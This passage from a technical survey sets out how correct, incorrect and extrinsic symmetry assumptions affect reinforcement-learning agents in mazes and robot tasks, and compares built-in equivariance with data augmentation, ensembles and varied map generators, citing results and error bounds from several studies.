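The digits come from *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same research group. The original definitions classified a task as a whole. The follow-up classifies each pair of an input and a transformation, so a single task can contain all three types.

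Equivariance in mazes can also be correct, incorrect or extrinsic. If a generator produces every orientation equally often and the rules don't depend on direction, equivariance to quarter-turns is correct. If a draught pushes the agent towards the bottom of the page, it is incorrect, because the rules now depend on direction. If the start is always in the left-hand column, equivariance to half-turns is extrinsic, because a half-turn moves the start to the right-hand column, where the generator never places it.

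### The errors that an incorrect symmetry forces

An invariant classifier has to give every member of an orbit the same label. If the true labels differ, the best it can do is choose the most common one. For orbits whose members are all equally likely, the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues gives the limit

accuracy ≤ Σ c_p p,

where p is the share of an orbit that has its most common label, and c_p is the fraction of inputs that belong to orbits with that share.

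Their example used pairs of pictures of three toy ducks. The second picture showed the ducks rotated by one of eight angles, and the network had to name the angle. They then reversed the sign of the answer whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one. Rotating the whole scene can change which duck is on the left, so invariance to rotation became incorrect. Reversing the sign doesn't affect rotations of 0° and 180°, which make up a quarter of the cases. In the other three quarters, half of each orbit has one label and half has the other. The equivariant network's accuracy is therefore limited to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. It reached that limit, and an ordinary network did better.

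In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues removed the assumption that members of an orbit are equally likely. The minimum error is then the total probability of all inputs whose label differs from the most probable label in their orbit. If an orbit has two members with different labels, occurring with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, the classifier should predict the first member's label for both and will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

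Under this theory, a network invariant to rotations and reflections can classify at most 90% of printed digits correctly, because it must confuse 6 with 9. The invariant network scored 92.5%, and an ordinary network scored 96.6%. The invariant network probably exceeded the limit because in some fonts a rotated 9 doesn't look exactly like a 6. It still identified only 63% of the sixes and 76% of the nines.

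A similar limit applies to numerical predictions such as the value of a state. An invariant network has to predict one number for the whole orbit, so its mean squared error is at least the variance of the true values within the orbit. Predicting their average achieves this minimum. If a maze is worth 0.9 in one orientation and 0.7 in another, and both are equally common, the best prediction is 0.8, with a mean squared error of 0.01. The same calculation applies to an equivariant output, such as a direction, once each true answer is turned back to a common orientation.

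These limits assume a network that can represent any function with the given symmetry, so more data or a larger network of the same kind can't overcome them. In one experiment, a robot arm had two kinds of task. Mirror symmetry is correct for the first, stacking a triangle on a cube, but incorrect for the second, pushing a red cube left and a yellow triangle right. A policy that treats mirrored scenes alike can't distinguish left from right, so it succeeds at the pushing task at most half the time. If a fraction c of the tasks are stacking tasks, its overall success rate is at most 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to this limit.

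### When the transformed copy never occurs

Extrinsic equivariance doesn't force errors of this kind, because the transformed inputs never occur in the task and so have no correct answers to conflict with. It can even help. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on five tasks, such as picking up a block, with a camera that viewed the table at an angle. Rotating the camera's picture is not the same as rotating the objects on the table, and it produces an image the camera would never record. The equivariant agent still learned better than all the ordinary ones. Its performance fell as the camera tilted further from the vertical, especially between 30° and 15° above the table, where a rotated picture looks little like a picture of rotated objects.

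The researchers then made the symmetry incorrect by reflecting the camera image at random at every step, while the correct action stayed the same. The equivariant agent barely learned, but an ordinary agent still found a useful policy.

Extrinsic equivariance can also hurt performance, as the 2023 paper shows with four points at the corners of a square. Two diagonally opposite corners lie slightly above the page and have one label, and the other two lie slightly below it and have the other label, so the page separates the two classes. A classifier that is invariant to swapping above and below can't use height, so it has to separate the classes using only the points' positions on the flat square. No straight line can do this, so a linear classifier with this invariance gets at most three of the four points right. The symmetry is extrinsic because the mirrored points never occur in the data.

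In the robot's sorting task, Wang and colleagues coloured the left side of the table with one set of grey shades and the right side with another, so a mirrored picture, with the shades on the wrong sides, never occurs. The equivariant policy could then tell left from right, but only by learning which shades belong on which side. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, while an ordinary network, which can tell left from right directly, succeeded 99.5% of the time.

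Equivariance seems to hurt when an input's orientation carries information about the right answer. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) measures this by comparing how well a model can predict the answer from an input's alignment alone with how well it does by guessing. In a constructed example, every molecule was aligned so that its dipole moment, the direction in which its charge is lopsided, lay along the vertical axis. A network without the symmetry could use the alignment to predict the dipole, and it beat an equivariant network, which could not. The measure was generally higher on tasks where equivariance hurt, but nobody has yet found a threshold above which designers should avoid equivariance.

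Exploiting such information can help or hurt, depending on where the agent will be tested. If a maze generator always puts the goal in the top-right corner, an ordinary agent can learn to head up and right without looking for the goal. This works on new layouts from the same generator but fails on layouts where the goal is elsewhere. The 2023 theory doesn't cover that failure, because it assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs.

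The symmetry guarantee also doesn't cover a test on rotated maps. The rotations may be extrinsic in training, meaning that they produce maps the agent never sees there, but correct in the test. Built-in symmetry has the most to offer in this case. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) reports a simple numerical example in which a network with a built-in mirror symmetry learned from positive inputs only. The symmetry improved its predictions for negative inputs without worsening those for positive inputs.

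### Turning the map, or only the agent and goal

Whether a symmetry is correct for a maze also depends on what turns. In the next diagram, A is the agent:

```
original     whole map turned    only agent and goal turned
A # .        . . A               . # A
. . .        . . #               . . .
. . G        G . .               G . .
```

The agent should move down in the first picture and left in the second, where the whole map has turned. In the third, the agent and the goal have turned but the wall has not. An equivariant agent that observes only the positions of itself and the goal can't distinguish the second and third pictures, so it moves left in both and hits the wall in the third.

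An agent that observes the whole map can distinguish them. For that agent, the third picture is a new layout from another orbit, not a transformed copy of the first, so equivariance doesn't determine the agent's behaviour there. The kind of failure this picture causes therefore depends on whether the agent's observation includes the walls.

Turning only the agent and the goal is safe when the walls look the same after the turn. According to the table for Burnside's lemma, this is true of 16 of the 65,536 grids for a quarter-turn and 256 (0.4%) for a half-turn. A designer who wants to use rotations should therefore include the walls in the observation or check each layout.

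Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) met a related problem in *OvercookedV2* when they tested other-play. This training method uses a game's symmetries to stop cooperating agents from settling on arbitrary signals, such as a particular ingredient placed on a counter. It needs a list of the symmetries in advance, and the researchers note that no single list is valid for every kitchen. For example, two ingredients may be interchangeable in a kitchen where their piles are equally far from the pot, but not where one pile is much further away.

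In the study's own kitchens, the symmetry exchanged recipe ingredients rather than rotating the floor plan. Other-play improved scores with unfamiliar partners in most kitchens. In one, the average rose from −81 to −3, though agents scored 121 with the partners they had trained with. Knowing a valid symmetry therefore helped but did not solve the coordination problem.

### How one wall affects four moves

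Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, worked out what happens when an agent assumes a symmetry that the walls break. An equivariant agent has to give rotated situations the same value, so it learns as if each one behaved like the average of them all. The averaged process has the rewards and transitions

R̄(s, a) = (1/|G|) Σ R(g s, g a)

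T̄(s′ | s, a) = (1/|G|) Σ T(g s′ | g s, g a),

where the sums run over the group. This process is symmetric by construction, but it may differ from the real one. The reward error ε_R(s, a) is the absolute difference between R and R̄. The transition error is

ε_T(s, a) = ½ Σ |T(s′ | s, a) − T̄(s′ | s, a)|,

with the sum over next states. It is 0 when the two processes behave identically and 1 when they never lead to the same place.

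In the maze with one wall, turning the agent and the goal together gives four situations. The move "down" from the top-left corner turns into a different move in each:

| Agent's corner | Turned move | What really happens | Averaged process | Transition error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Down | Moves | Moves 3/4, stays 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Top right | Left | Stays (wall) | Moves 3/4, stays 1/4 | 3/4 |
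| Bottom right | Up | Moves | Moves 3/4, stays 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bottom left | Right | Moves | Moves 3/4, stays 1/4 | 1/4 |

At the blocked move, the real probability of staying put is 1 and the averaged probability is 1/4, so the error is ½ (3/4 + 3/4) = 3/4. At each free move, the real probability of moving is 1 and the averaged probability is 3/4, so the error is ½ (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/4. Averaging therefore causes errors in the three moves the wall doesn't block as well.

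With γ = 0.9, a square four moves from the goal has a value of 0.729 and one three moves away has a value of 0.81. If the agent uses these values, the averaged process gives each of the four moves a Q-value of 0.9 × (¾ × 0.81 + ¼ × 0.729), or about 0.711. The true Q-values are 0.729 for the free moves and 0.656 for the blocked one, so the agent overrates the blocked move by 0.055 and underrates each free move by 0.018.

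The agent has another sensible move from each corner, which is "right" from the top left and the corresponding rotated move from the others. The wall blocks one of these four moves too, so both options are equally good in the averaged process. A deterministic equivariant policy must use the same option in every corner, up to rotation, so it gets stuck in one corner and solves at most three of the four situations. This matches the accuracy limit described above. An ordinary policy can solve all four because it can choose between the options separately in each corner. An equivariant policy that picks between the options at random will eventually get past the wall, but it will waste some moves.

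### From one step to the whole map

Errors also spread from one state to the next when the agent calculates values with the Bellman equation. Chang and colleagues first bound the error in a single step of this calculation:

δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γ V_max ε_T(s, a),

where V_max is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. Now let d be the largest difference between the optimal Q-values of the real process and those of the averaged one. A single step adds an error of at most δ, and the values of later states bring in an error of at most γd. So d ≤ δ + γd, where δ now stands for its largest value anywhere, and therefore

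d ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the step error can grow tenfold, and with γ = 0.99 a hundredfold.

This bound is a worst case and is often very loose. In the grid from Chang and colleagues' experiments, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for every other step, and γ is 0.99. For a transition error of 3/4, the formula gives a one-step error of 148.5 and a difference in Q-values of up to 14,850, but every optimal value in that grid lies between −1 and 1. The bound shows that the damage depends on the size of the local errors and on how far ahead the agent looks, but it isn't useful for predicting the damage in a given maze.

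The researchers also mapped the spread directly by calculating the optimal values in a grid, turning the goal by 90° without moving the obstacles, and comparing the values in matching squares. The differences were largest near obstacles but extended well into the open floor around them. An equivariant agent trained in the grid made poor moves in some of these places. The researchers had added random slips to the agent's movement to make the effect easier to see, so the effect would probably be weaker in an ordinary maze.

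In supervised learning, a network learns from correct answers instead of its own estimates, so errors do not spread this way. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* broke a symmetry by increasing amounts, and predictions worsened gradually, mostly in the region where the symmetry failed.

### Switching the symmetry off where it fails

Chang and colleagues propose keeping the symmetry where it holds and dropping it elsewhere. A gate λ(s, a) mixes the two processes, ranging from 0 for only the averaged process to 1 for only the real one. The error in Q-values is then at most the largest value of (1 − λ)δ, divided by 1 − γ. This bound is zero if the gate is 1 wherever the symmetry fails.

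The agent doesn't know in advance where that is, so it learns the gate from experience:

1. It trains two networks to predict the result of each move. One is equivariant and the other is not.
2. It measures how much their predictions differ. Both can be accurate where the symmetry holds, but near a wall the equivariant one can only predict the average.
3. It marks the moves with unusually large differences as symmetry-breaking, and trains the gate to recognise them.
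4. It keeps two estimates of each Q-value, one equivariant and one unrestricted, and uses the gate to choose between them.

In the maze with one wall, accurate predictors would differ by 3/4 at the blocked move and by 1/4 at the three free ones. A threshold between 1/4 and 3/4 would mark only the blocked move. That may be enough in practice, because the equivariant estimate would then learn only from the three free moves, which agree with one another.

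Chang and colleagues tested their agent, PE-DQN, mainly on a 15 by 15 grid with 0 to 40 obstacles. They compared it with an ordinary DQN agent, a strictly equivariant agent and two agents that relax the symmetry everywhere. Each agent observed only its own position and the goal's, and trained for 100,000 steps with five random seeds. In the plotted return curves, PE-DQN matched the strictly equivariant agent when there were no obstacles. As the number of obstacles rose, the strictly equivariant agent's returns fell much faster than the others', while PE-DQN kept the highest returns and its lead grew.

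The averaging helps explain why the strict agent's performance fell so much. An obstacle in open floor blocks four moves, one from each side, and each blocked move also distorts its three rotated copies. Forty obstacles can therefore affect up to 640 of the grid's 900 combinations of square and move.

PE-DQN also did best when half of the obstacles became squares that the agent could cross for a penalty of 0.5. This change breaks the symmetry of the rewards rather than the transitions. In a third version, with 40 obstacles, each move went in the intended direction only 65% of the time. The strictly equivariant agent did somewhat better there because it sometimes got past an obstacle by chance.

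The results for simulated robots were more mixed. They used PE-SAC, a version of the method for continuous movements.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Swimmer, where the symmetry is nearly exact | Strict equivariance did slightly better than PE-SAC |
| Hopper | PE-SAC learned fastest, but an ordinary agent finished slightly higher |
| Ant | PE-SAC learned fastest and finished highest |
| Fetch arm, reaching for a position | PE-SAC and strict equivariance did about equally well |
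| UR5e arm, reaching for a position and angle | Strict equivariance became unstable or collapsed, and PE-SAC did best |

On the UR5e arm, PE-SAC succeeded by relying mostly on its unrestricted network. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that when something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere, the method offers little advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. The extra networks also slow training. The grid experiments don't measure transfer to new layouts, because the obstacles stayed in place and the agents could not observe them. An agent that had learned where the obstacles were would have to learn again if they moved.

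### Turning the hole but not the robot

A robot arm's surroundings can break a symmetry even when the task itself looks unchanged. In *Where Does the Symmetry Break?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated arm that had learned to insert a small part into a vertical hole with 0.22 mm of clearance. The policy had taken about three days to train and could not handle tilted holes. Without changing its network, the researchers converted its position readings into the hole's frame of reference, in which a tilted hole looks vertical, and then rotated its commands back before sending them to the arm.

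This turns the task but leaves the robot's base on the table and gravity pointing down, much as the agent and goal turned in the maze while the wall stayed put. The arm has to bend differently to reach the same position relative to the hole. As a result, four things differ from training:

- The policy reads unfamiliar joint angles.
- The tool gives way and resists movement differently when something pushes on it.
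- The joints may be closer to their limits.
- Loads on the hand pull in a different direction relative to the hole.

Starting just above the hole, the policy succeeded 91% of the time when the hole was vertical and 89% when it tilted 15° away from the robot. The next table gives success rates for larger tilts. The researchers corrected all four differences in the simulator for the middle column, for example by feeding the policy the joint angles of an imaginary robot whose base had turned with the hole. They turned the base and the loads as well as the hole for the last column, which recreates the vertical task apart from small errors in the hole's estimated position.

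| Tilt | Only the task turned | Four differences corrected | Robot and loads turned too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° away from the robot | 73% | 89% | 91% |
| 45° away from the robot | 45% | 87% | 90% |
| 30° sideways | 53% | 77% | 89% |

For the two tilts away from the robot, the joint angles and the tool's stiffness and damping accounted for more than half of the loss, and the loads accounted for between a quarter and a third. The sideways tilt caused a further problem because the policy had learned to let go of the part and let gravity settle it in the hole, which works less well when gravity pulls the part against the side.

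A different insertion policy, which doesn't take joint angles as input and carries no load, still succeeded 98% of the time at the same sideways tilt. How much a broken symmetry lowers performance therefore depends on the agent's design as well as the layout.

Further training, a fifth as much as the original, recovered much of the loss. On the full task, which includes picking up and carrying the part, success rates at tilts of 15°, 30° and 45° away from the robot rose from 12–44% to 73–76%.

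All of these measurements come from simulation, and Huang and colleagues plan to repeat the main tests on a real arm. They also plan to retrain the policy in four variants, including one without joint-angle readings and one without the load, to test whether their corrections predict how much each change would save. Finally, they plan to compare the further training with training that doesn't use the hole's frame of reference.

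## Whether varied training makes built-in symmetry unnecessary

An ordinary network can learn a symmetry from examples if it trains on the same task in several orientations. The generator that turns half its Overcooked kitchens sideways relies on this. If such training works well enough, designers can avoid the risks of building the symmetry in, such as forcing a policy to treat two corners alike when a wall blocks only one. But a network that sees too few orientations may fail in the ones between them.

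### A robot arm in a few positions

Weltevrede and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated two-jointed arm. Its shoulder sits on a circle around a target that its hand has to reach. The agent observes the positions of the shoulder, elbow and hand relative to the target, and sets the torque, or turning force, at each joint. Turning the whole arm around the target changes these positions but not the correct torques, so the best policy is invariant to rotation.

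The shoulder occupied two, four or eight evenly spaced positions on the circle during training, but could be anywhere on the circle during testing. The full symmetry group G therefore contains every rotation of the plane, while training covered only a subgroup B, a smaller set of rotations that is itself a group. With four positions, B is the group of quarter-turns.

The agents learned by policy distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the actions of an existing teacher policy. The teacher was a handwritten sequence of torques that is optimal from the arm's starting pose. Because the students had correct examples to copy, poor exploration could not explain a failure at a new angle.

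The distance between B and G is

κ = max over g in G of (min over b in B of ‖g − b‖).

κ is the largest distance from any rotation g to its nearest training rotation b. Here g and b are the matrices that rotate the coordinates, and ‖g − b‖ is the greatest distance between gv and bv over all vectors v of length 1.

With n evenly spaced training positions, neighbours are 360°/n apart, so the farthest test position is 180°/n from the nearest one. The straight-line distance between two points separated by an angle θ on a circle of radius 1 is 2 sin(θ/2). In radians, this gives κ = 2 sin(π/(2n)), which is about 1.41 for two positions, 0.77 for four and 0.39 for eight.

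### A bound on the loss at new angles

Weltevrede and colleagues proved a limit on how much return such students can lose. Train N students from different random starting weights and average their outputs. Under the theorem's assumptions, with probability at least 1 − ε,

J* − J ≤ K (κ C₁ + C₂ / √N),

where J* is the best possible expected return in the test contexts and J is the return of the averaged policy. C₁ and C₂ depend on the network, the training data and the test states, and C₂ also depends on ε. The factor in front is

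K = L_R / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_T (1 + L_π))].

The three L's measure smoothness. L_R and L_T limit how quickly the reward and the next state can change with the state and action, and L_π limits how quickly the student policy's action can change with the state.

The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine averaging infinitely many students. If the networks are very wide, their average action in a state is a weighted sum of the teacher's actions, with weights that depend on how similar the state is to each training state. Turning the state by a member of B only shuffles these similarities among training states with the same correct action, so the average stays the same. Any other rotation is within κ of a member of B, so it changes the average by at most κ times a constant.
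2. After enough training, the average matches the teacher on every training state. Every test state is a rotation of a training state, so the average action there is also within κ times a constant of the best action.
3. The average of N students differs from the average of infinitely many by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as with any random sample.
4. Because the task is smooth, small errors in the actions cause only a limited loss of return.

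The first step comes from Gerken and Kessel (2024), *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*.

The assumptions are strict. The networks must be infinitely wide, the policy must output a single number, and the teacher must be optimal in every training context. The formula also requires γ L_T (1 + L_π) to be less than 1. With γ = 0.9 and L_T = 1, the student's action may then change by at most about 0.11 for each unit of change in the state. Collisions break the smoothness assumption because a tiny change in position can determine whether the agent hits a wall. Weltevrede and colleagues note that their arm has nothing to collide with, but an agent in most mazes does.

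The theorem also applies only to test states that are rotations of training states, so it covers no more new wall arrangements than built-in symmetry does.

### What the students did at new angles

The experiment relaxed several of the assumptions. The networks had three layers of only 64, 64 and 32 units, the policy controlled two joints, and the reward was not smooth. The table gives the average return of single students over 20 random seeds.

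| Training positions | κ | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The same torques work at every angle, so a network with built-in rotation invariance would have earned about 1.17 at every position after copying the teacher at just one. Weltevrede and colleagues did not train such a network, but this result follows from the symmetry. An ordinary network had to copy the teacher at eight positions to come close to 1.17.

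Each doubling of the number of positions roughly halves κ. The shortfall from 1.17 also halved at first, from 0.78 to 0.39, but then fell much more sharply, to 0.06. The theorem allows this because it gives only an upper bound on the loss.

Averaging more students also raised the test return. With four training positions, it was 0.78 for one student, 0.86 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. Using a hundred students closed about half of the shortfall, whereas training a single student at eight positions closed about 85% of it. In the bound, a larger ensemble reduces only the 1/√N term and leaves the κ term unchanged.

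### Random variety did as well as exact rotations

In the next experiment, the arm's starting pose varied as well as the position of its shoulder. Training used four shoulder positions, each with its own random pose, and testing used random positions and random poses. Weltevrede and colleagues compared three sets of examples:

| Starting points in the training data | Training return | Test return |
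|---|---|---|
| Four positions, one random pose at each | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| The same, plus each pose at the other three positions | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| The same four, plus 12 new random poses | 1.14 | 0.49 |

The middle set adds 12 exact rotated copies, which complete the quarter-turn symmetry. The last set instead adds 12 random starting points that don't complete any symmetry, yet it helped just as much. This makes sense because the test also varied the pose, and the rotated copies still contained only four different poses, while the random set contained 16.

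Weltevrede and colleagues conclude that data augmentation does more than teach a symmetry. It may also make accidental patterns in the training data harder to exploit. All the students still did far worse in the test than in training. An invariant network would in effect learn from the rotated copies without having to train on them, so the 12 random poses could have taught it something further, but the experiment did not include that combination.

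The last experiment used Four Rooms, where Weltevrede and colleagues see no symmetry central to generalising to new layouts. The teacher was a PPO agent trained on 200 layouts with Explore-Go, which explores at the start of each episode. It scored 0.92 on those layouts and 0.74 on 200 new ones. Students learned from 500,000 states, all from the original 200 layouts. One training set contained only the teacher's usual routes. Another contained the teacher's routes from extra starting points that an exploring agent had reached, and a third mixed the teacher's usual routes with states from the exploring agent's wandering.

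Both of the more varied sets led to significantly better results on new layouts than the usual routes. Ensembles of ten students beat single students with every set. The ensemble trained on the routes from extra starting points also did significantly better than its teacher, and collecting those routes took only about 12% more steps than the teacher used in training.

Varied states helped only when they came with good actions. In these tests, the students copied the teacher's probabilities in every state, including states that only the exploring agent had visited. When they copied the recorded actions instead, the test score with the mixed set was just 0.15 for one student and 0.20 for ten, because half of the actions came from an agent that was not trying to reach the goal. Rotating a solved maze gives the agent a new maze along with its solution, but the agent still has to find a solution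 for a new arrangement of walls.

### How an average can be symmetric when its members are not

Data augmentation corrects a network's mistakes on the training layouts and their rotated copies, but nothing forces the network to treat different orientations of other layouts alike. In Wang's test, for example, the ordinary network made far larger errors in some orientations it had not trained on.

*SEIS* is a method for measuring symmetry inside image-recognition networks. Augmentation, or training with rotated, shifted and otherwise distorted pictures, raised a standard network's equivariance score from about 0.45 to about 0.62 (*SEIS*, 2026). This score describes the network's internal representation and does not show how it would act in a maze.

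An ensemble can be symmetric even if its members are not. Gerken and Kessel showed this for an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks trained on every transformed copy of their data. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024) proved in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* that the result does not require infinite width.

To see why, suppose a network trains on a set of mazes and all their mirror images. Suppose also that it has a twin with the same starting weights, except that the weights for each square are moved to the mirrored square and the weights for "left" and "right" are swapped. If the random starting weights favour neither side, the twin's are as likely as the original's. Mirroring the training set leaves its contents unchanged, so training changes the twin's weights in the same way as the original's, but mirrored.

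On a maze that neither network has seen, the original might give the correct move, "right", a probability of 0.9. On the mirrored maze, it might give the correct move, "left", only 0.5. The twin then gives 0.5 on the maze and 0.9 on its mirror image:

| Network | "Right" on the maze | "Left" on the mirrored maze |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Twin | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 |

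The average is equivariant on this maze, although neither network is. The same argument holds for any maze, including those far from the training data. It would also hold if both networks favoured a wrong move, so averaging does not make the policy correct.

The average over all possible starting weights is exactly symmetric, but a real ensemble contains only a sample of them. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) notes that most individual networks trained with augmentation are not equivariant. In its experiment with handwritten digits, the outputs of augmented ensembles on unfamiliar images moved closer to those of equivariant ensembles as the number of networks grew.

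For a small symmetry group, a designer can make one ordinary network exactly equivariant by averaging its answers over all rotations of the maze, much as Equivariant MuZero does. Gerken and Kessel point out that the memory this takes depends on the size of the orbit, while an ensemble's memory use depends on the number of networks. For quarter-turns, four copies of the input are enough, while an ensemble of a hundred students left the robot arm well short of full invariance. One advantage of an ensemble is that disagreement among its members indicates how uncertain they are.

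### More data and more computing power

Outside reinforcement learning, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested whether the benefit of equivariance disappears at larger scales. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in three dimensions, training both to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide. The task has exact rotational symmetry as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene.

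One set of experiments kept the amount of computation fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant transformer did much better than the ordinary one when there were few examples. Augmentation closed this gap, but only when the ordinary transformer trained on each example thousands of times, with a new random transformation each time. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference.

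In the other set, examples were practically unlimited and the amount of computation varied a thousandfold, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. If more data were enough to replace built-in symmetry, the two transformers should have done equally well here. Instead, the equivariant one had about half the error at every budget. With C standing for the number of operations, the curves that best fit the results are

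ordinary error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant error = 0.14 / C^0.236.

According to these curves, the ordinary transformer needs about 12 times as much computation to match an equivariant one trained with 10¹⁸ operations. Given ten times more computation, the ordinary transformer does best with about five times as much data and a network twice the size, while the equivariant one does best with about twice the data and a network nearly five times the size.

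The practical saving may be much smaller, because the operation count is idealised. Equivariant networks are harder to run efficiently, and Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same operation count could differ up to tenfold in training time. Their equivariant transformer also represents free movement and gravity very compactly, so its advantage may not come from symmetry alone.

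Brehmer and colleagues could not tell whether the advantage would grow or shrink at larger scales, because the two exponents are equal within their margins of error. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that it grew when they trained networks to predict the energy of groups of atoms. The error of equivariant networks fell faster than that of non-equivariant ones as data, network size and computation increased. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh argue that designers should not leave a network to discover basic symmetries, especially at large scale.

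However, Brehmer and colleagues mention prominent models of protein folding and molecular shape whose designers saw no benefit from equivariance and used ordinary networks with data augmentation. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites a study that found no advantage from equivariance in image classification. It also cites a study on labelling the parts of spherical images, where equivariant networks did significantly better than ordinary networks trained with augmentation, and larger networks and datasets did not fully close the gap. The value of built-in symmetry at scale seems to depend on the task, and none of these studies trained a reinforcement learning agent.

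### When variety is enough

A calculation with the toy maze generator shows how much variety an agent needs if it must encounter every orientation in training. The generator has 105 orbits of four layouts each, and the table gives the expected share of these orbits that the agent has encountered after a given number of random draws.

| Random draws | Orbits met in at least one orientation | Orbits met in all four |
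|---|---|---|
| 105 | 63% | 0.2% |
| 420 | 98% | 16% |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 97% |

An equivariant agent needs to master only one member of each orbit, so the middle column applies to it. The right-hand column would apply to an ordinary agent that memorised its mazes. Real networks fall in between because they can learn what the orientations have in common, as the robot arm's students partly did. With augmentation, the agent trains on all four orientations of every layout it meets, so the two columns become the same.

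Varied training can therefore replace the constraint when the symmetry group is small, layouts are plentiful and the agent can train for a long time. A grid has only four quarter-turns, and training on all of them makes κ zero. Larger groups are harder to cover. Halving κ takes twice as many training positions for rotations in a plane, and about eight times as many for rotations in three dimensions, which can vary in three independent ways.

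Built-in symmetry helps more when there are few training layouts, which is why Equivariant MuZero's lead shrank with more training maps. The same probably holds for the robot arm, where an ordinary student trained on two positions earned only a third of its training return at new angles.

Augmentation requires much of the same knowledge as an equivariant network, because the designer has to know how actions transform. This can take considerable work in robotics. *Pix2Act* (2026), for example, projects a robot's planned movements onto the camera image so that it can transform both together. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) similarly makes new sequences of movements from old ones, without collecting more data from the environment.

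A generator that turns its layouts at random requires less knowledge than augmentation, because the designer only has to turn the map and the agent learns by playing which moves work. It is also safer when the designer is wrong about the symmetry. If a draught pushes the agent down the page, the agent is still pushed down the page when it plays the turned maze, and can learn to allow for it. Augmentation would instead give it a turned copy of an old move, with the draught blowing in the wrong direction.

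A designer can also combine built-in symmetry with varied layouts. The symmetry lets the agent apply what it learns about one layout to that layout's symmetric copies, while a generator provides layouts that are not symmetric copies of earlier ones. In the Frozen Lake experiment by Cioba and colleagues, built-in symmetry helped even though every training layout was newly generated.

When a generator can supply unlimited layouts in every orientation, the remaining reason to build in symmetry is that it may save computation. The results of Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the saving could be large. But an equivariant network can also run more slowly, as the symmetric transformers did on Procgen, and an ordinary agent could then play more layouts in the same time.

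## How far a generator's variety carries

Even with unlimited generated layouts, an agent's training doesn't include layouts the generator can't produce. For example, Justesen and colleagues trained Zelda agents on generated levels, and the agents scored worse than random play on one of the human-designed levels.

An agent may fail on an unseen layout because it lacks a skill, as when a robot that has only driven around scattered obstacles enters a maze. It may also have the skill but head for the wrong place because the generator always put the goal in the same spot. More variety in training can help with both problems, but only if the generator varies the relevant features, such as the arrangement of obstacles in the first case and the position of the goal in the second.

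### One robot, four kinds of map

Jestel and colleagues measured how well a policy trained on one generator's maps copes with another's. Their simulated robot has to drive to a goal without hitting anything. It has no map, only a laser scan of its surroundings, the direction and distance of the goal, and its own speed. The four generators work as follows:

- The sparse generator scatters obstacles of random shape and size, leaving gaps wide enough to drive through.
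- The maze generator builds a loop-free maze with Prim's algorithm, then removes some walls to open up alternative routes.
- The graph generator places random points, links them into a network and turns the links into corridors, which meet at irregular angles.
- The tile-based generator uses an algorithm called Wave Function Collapse, which fits tiles together according to rules about which may be neighbours. Its four tile sets produce obstacle fields, labyrinths, warehouses and caverns.

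Jestel and colleagues trained a specialist policy on each generator and a combined policy on all four in equal proportion. Every policy trained for 100 million steps, with new maps every million steps. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each policy on 1,000 new maps per generator. The robot succeeded if it reached the goal within 51.2 seconds without a collision. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last column averages each specialist's results on the three generators it did not train on.

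| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile-based | Mean | Mean on unfamiliar generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 | 34.5 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 | 64.0 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 75.0 |
| Tile-based | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 | 83.7 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 | none |

The agent trained only on mazes succeeded on 84.6% of sparse maps, but the agent trained only on sparse maps succeeded on just 3.3% of mazes. The latter drove straight at the goal, which works among scattered obstacles, and crashed in the other 96.7% of mazes.

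The tile-based specialist transferred best, probably because its generator produces the widest range of maps. It still failed on 41% of mazes, even though one of its tile sets makes labyrinths. The maze specialist trained on the hardest maps but transferred less well. It relied on walls to limit its speed, so in open areas it overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

The combined policy did about as well on each generator as that generator's specialist, although only a quarter of its training episodes came from there. Because it had trained on all four generators, the fair comparison for its 91.5% is the specialists' average score on their own generators, 91.2%. To find out how a combined policy handles a new kind of map, the researchers would have to train it on three generators and test it on the fourth, which they do not report doing.

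Their trials with a real robot come closer. The combined policy crossed an arena full of tables, traffic cones, containers and footballs, none of which had appeared in training. In a maze-like course, the robot drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. These were individual runs, so they illustrate the policy's behaviour but don't establish a success rate.

### Adding a planner or a memory

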